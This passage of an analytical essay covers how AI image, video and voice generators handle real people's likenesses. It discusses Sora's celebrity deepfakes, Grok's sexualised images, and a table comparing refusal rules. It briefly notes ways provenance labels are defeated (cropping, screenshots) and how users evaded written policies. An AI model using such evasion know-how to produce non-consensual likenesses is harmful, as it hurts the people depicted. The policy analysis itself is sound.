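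The feature couldn't protect people from users who got their likeness in some other way. After the launch in autumn 2025, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent or any payment to him. The families of the comedians Robin Williams and George Carlin and of Martin Luther King Jr. also raised concerns, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Hollywood's talent agencies had already objected. MPR News (2025) quotes United Talent Agency's demand for "controls, protections, and rightful compensation".

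On 20 October 2025, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA, two talent agencies and the agencies' trade association, promising to protect voices and likenesses in Sora. MacRumors reported that users would no longer be able to make videos with celebrities' likenesses or voices.

*Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, criticises OpenAI for strengthening its safeguards only after the release. This delay matters most to people without a talent agent. Cranston could get a joint statement within weeks, but a teacher who found herself in a video would have had to use an ordinary complaint form.

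The dead pose a separate problem because they can't create a character or withdraw one. A company can ban realistic videos of them, which would hinder history teachers, or ask their families, who may disagree with one another. Google's impersonation clause covers people "living or dead", but it applies only to deception, so it wouldn't stop a clearly labelled video that a family found painful.

By March 2026, OpenAI was expanding Sora to make videos from uploaded pictures. Mitchell reports that every video carried visible and invisible markers of its origin, and that OpenAI had internal tools to trace a video or its sound back to Sora. For pictures of people, OpenAI required an attestation from the user. This was a much weaker kind of permission than the one used for characters, because it did not come from the person in the picture.

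Companies that clone voices must also choose between asking the speaker and trusting the user. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a "voice consent gate" and provides example code, so that small developers don't have to design their own check. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies it examined failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. It recommended that companies use a technical method to confirm the speaker's consent.

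### When a written rule isn't enough

The Grok scandal shows that a policy achieves little without enforcement. A January 2025 version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* already prohibited violating a person's right of publicity and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". A year later, users were making sexualised pictures of real people with Grok. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites news estimates of about 1.8 million such images since 29 December 2025, and more than 6,000 an hour by 8 January. Canada's privacy commissioner quoted these estimates in a report but declined to determine an exact number.

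In mid-January, xAI said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The rule applies regardless of the user's purpose or the consent of the person pictured, so a swimwear model can't use Grok to change the colour of a bikini in her own photograph. That is a small loss compared with what the rule is meant to prevent.

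The policy's wording may have been part of the problem, since a user could argue that a picture of somebody in a bikini isn't pornographic. The August 2026 version, which is harder to evade, forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering their likeness to show them in any intimate or sexual context. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes an investigation by the magazine WIRED that found such images on the platform months after xAI promised to stop them.

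Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June 2026 that X Corp. and xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for collecting, using and disclosing personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes. The commissioner therefore held the companies responsible for obtaining consent, even though users typed the requests. Wu and colleagues report that both companies agreed to quarterly reporting and annual independent audits, but that the commissioner reserved judgement on whether these would work.

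Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies enforce their rules. Hoag and colleagues note that Google describes guardrails for celebrities on both prompts and finished images, while only one of the five safeguards in OpenAI's DALL·E 3 documentation mentions intellectual property. That safeguard changes the user's prompt, so a company can avoid some likenesses without refusing anything. But a longer list of safeguards doesn't prove a product is safer. Wu and colleagues argue that comparing products requires shared tests, and that testers should try a series of edits instead of single prompts. The Sony AI benchmark is a shared test and showed large differences in refusal rates, but it uses single prompts.

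For models that people run on their own computers, as Wu and colleagues point out, only the licence and the law remain.

### Three rules and six cases

Cases A to D from the beginning show what happens when a company turns each test into a rule. Two more cases involve consent and free speech. In case E, a user uploads a photograph of a private person and asks for a realistic picture of them at a party. The company doesn't know whether that person has agreed. In case F, a user asks for a realistic picture of a named politician riding a giant snail into parliament, as a parody.

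An intent-only rule blocks any request that seems to target a particular real person. A resemblance-only rule blocks any picture that software matches to someone in a gallery of famous people. Under a graded rule, the system redraws accidental likenesses, asks about consent when the request has a clear target, and refuses when harm is evident. The table shows each rule's errors and the people they affect.

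| Case | Intent only | Resemblance only | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Named actor in an advertisement | No error | No error | Accepts a false claim of consent; the actor bears it |
| B. Detective who looks like an actor | Allows the likeness; the actor bears it | Refuses an innocent request; the user bears it | Redraws the face; the user waits slightly longer |
| C. Named person, wrong face | Often blocks a harmless picture; the user bears it | Gives a malicious user a chance to try again; the named person bears it | Often asks an unnecessary question; the user bears it |
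| D. Detective who looks like nobody | No error | Blocks an occasional false match; the user bears it | Sometimes redraws a face unnecessarily; the user waits |
| E. Uploaded photo of a private person | Blocks users who have permission; they bear it | Misses a face outside the gallery; the private person bears it | Accepts a false claim of consent; the private person bears it |
| F. Parody of a politician | Blocks lawful satire; the user and audience bear it | Blocks lawful satire; the user and audience bear it | Refuses a satirist who honestly admits having no consent; the user and audience bear it |

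The entries assume that the software works as intended, apart from the false matches in D. If an intent-only rule tested for harmful intent instead of a target, it would allow the parody and most uploads. It would also allow many advertisements like the one in case A, because an advertiser has no reason to admit that the actor hasn't agreed.

Redrawing is the clearest improvement. If a filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of invented faces, a rule that blocks flagged faces refuses one innocent request in 100. If the company redraws each flagged face and the results are independent, only one request in 10,000 fails twice. Redrawing works less well for a memorised face. If the same face returns in 60 per cent of attempts, it will appear three times in a row about 22 per cent of the time. The company therefore needs to change the prompt or replace the face, as the system that Singh and colleagues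 tested did.

The question about consent is the weakest part of the graded rule, because an advertiser who lies in case A gets the picture while an honest satirist in case F doesn't. The company can ask advertisers for a contract instead of a ticked box. This would inconvenience a small business that has the actor's agreement only by phone, but it's reasonable to expect someone who plans to profit from another person's face to keep a record.

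For parodies of politicians, the company shouldn't ask about consent, since few politicians would agree to the snail. It could allow the picture if the joke is obvious or the picture is clearly labeled. Reviewers applying YouTube's *Impersonation policy* make a similar allowance after publication by considering whether the material is parody and whether it features public officials.

Somebody can crop out a label, and Wu and colleagues note that a screenshot can remove the origin data stored in a file. They also report that the authorities detained the publisher of a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post carried an AI label. A giant snail is safer than a label because nobody can crop it out without losing the point of the picture. A plausible scene, such as the same politician accepting an envelope, could deceive people as soon as it left its original page.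 If the company allows the snail and turns the envelope scene into a caricature, satirists lose some realism but can still make their point.

Case E is harder to fix. The company can refuse to generate nude images of the person without knowing who they are, but a picture of them fully clothed at a party could still end a marriage or get someone fired. If the company accepts the user's word, the person in the photograph bears the risk, although they may never have heard of the product. The company could require that person to record their own consent, as the creators of Sora's characters did, but an honest user with a photograph of their late grandmother couldn't comply.
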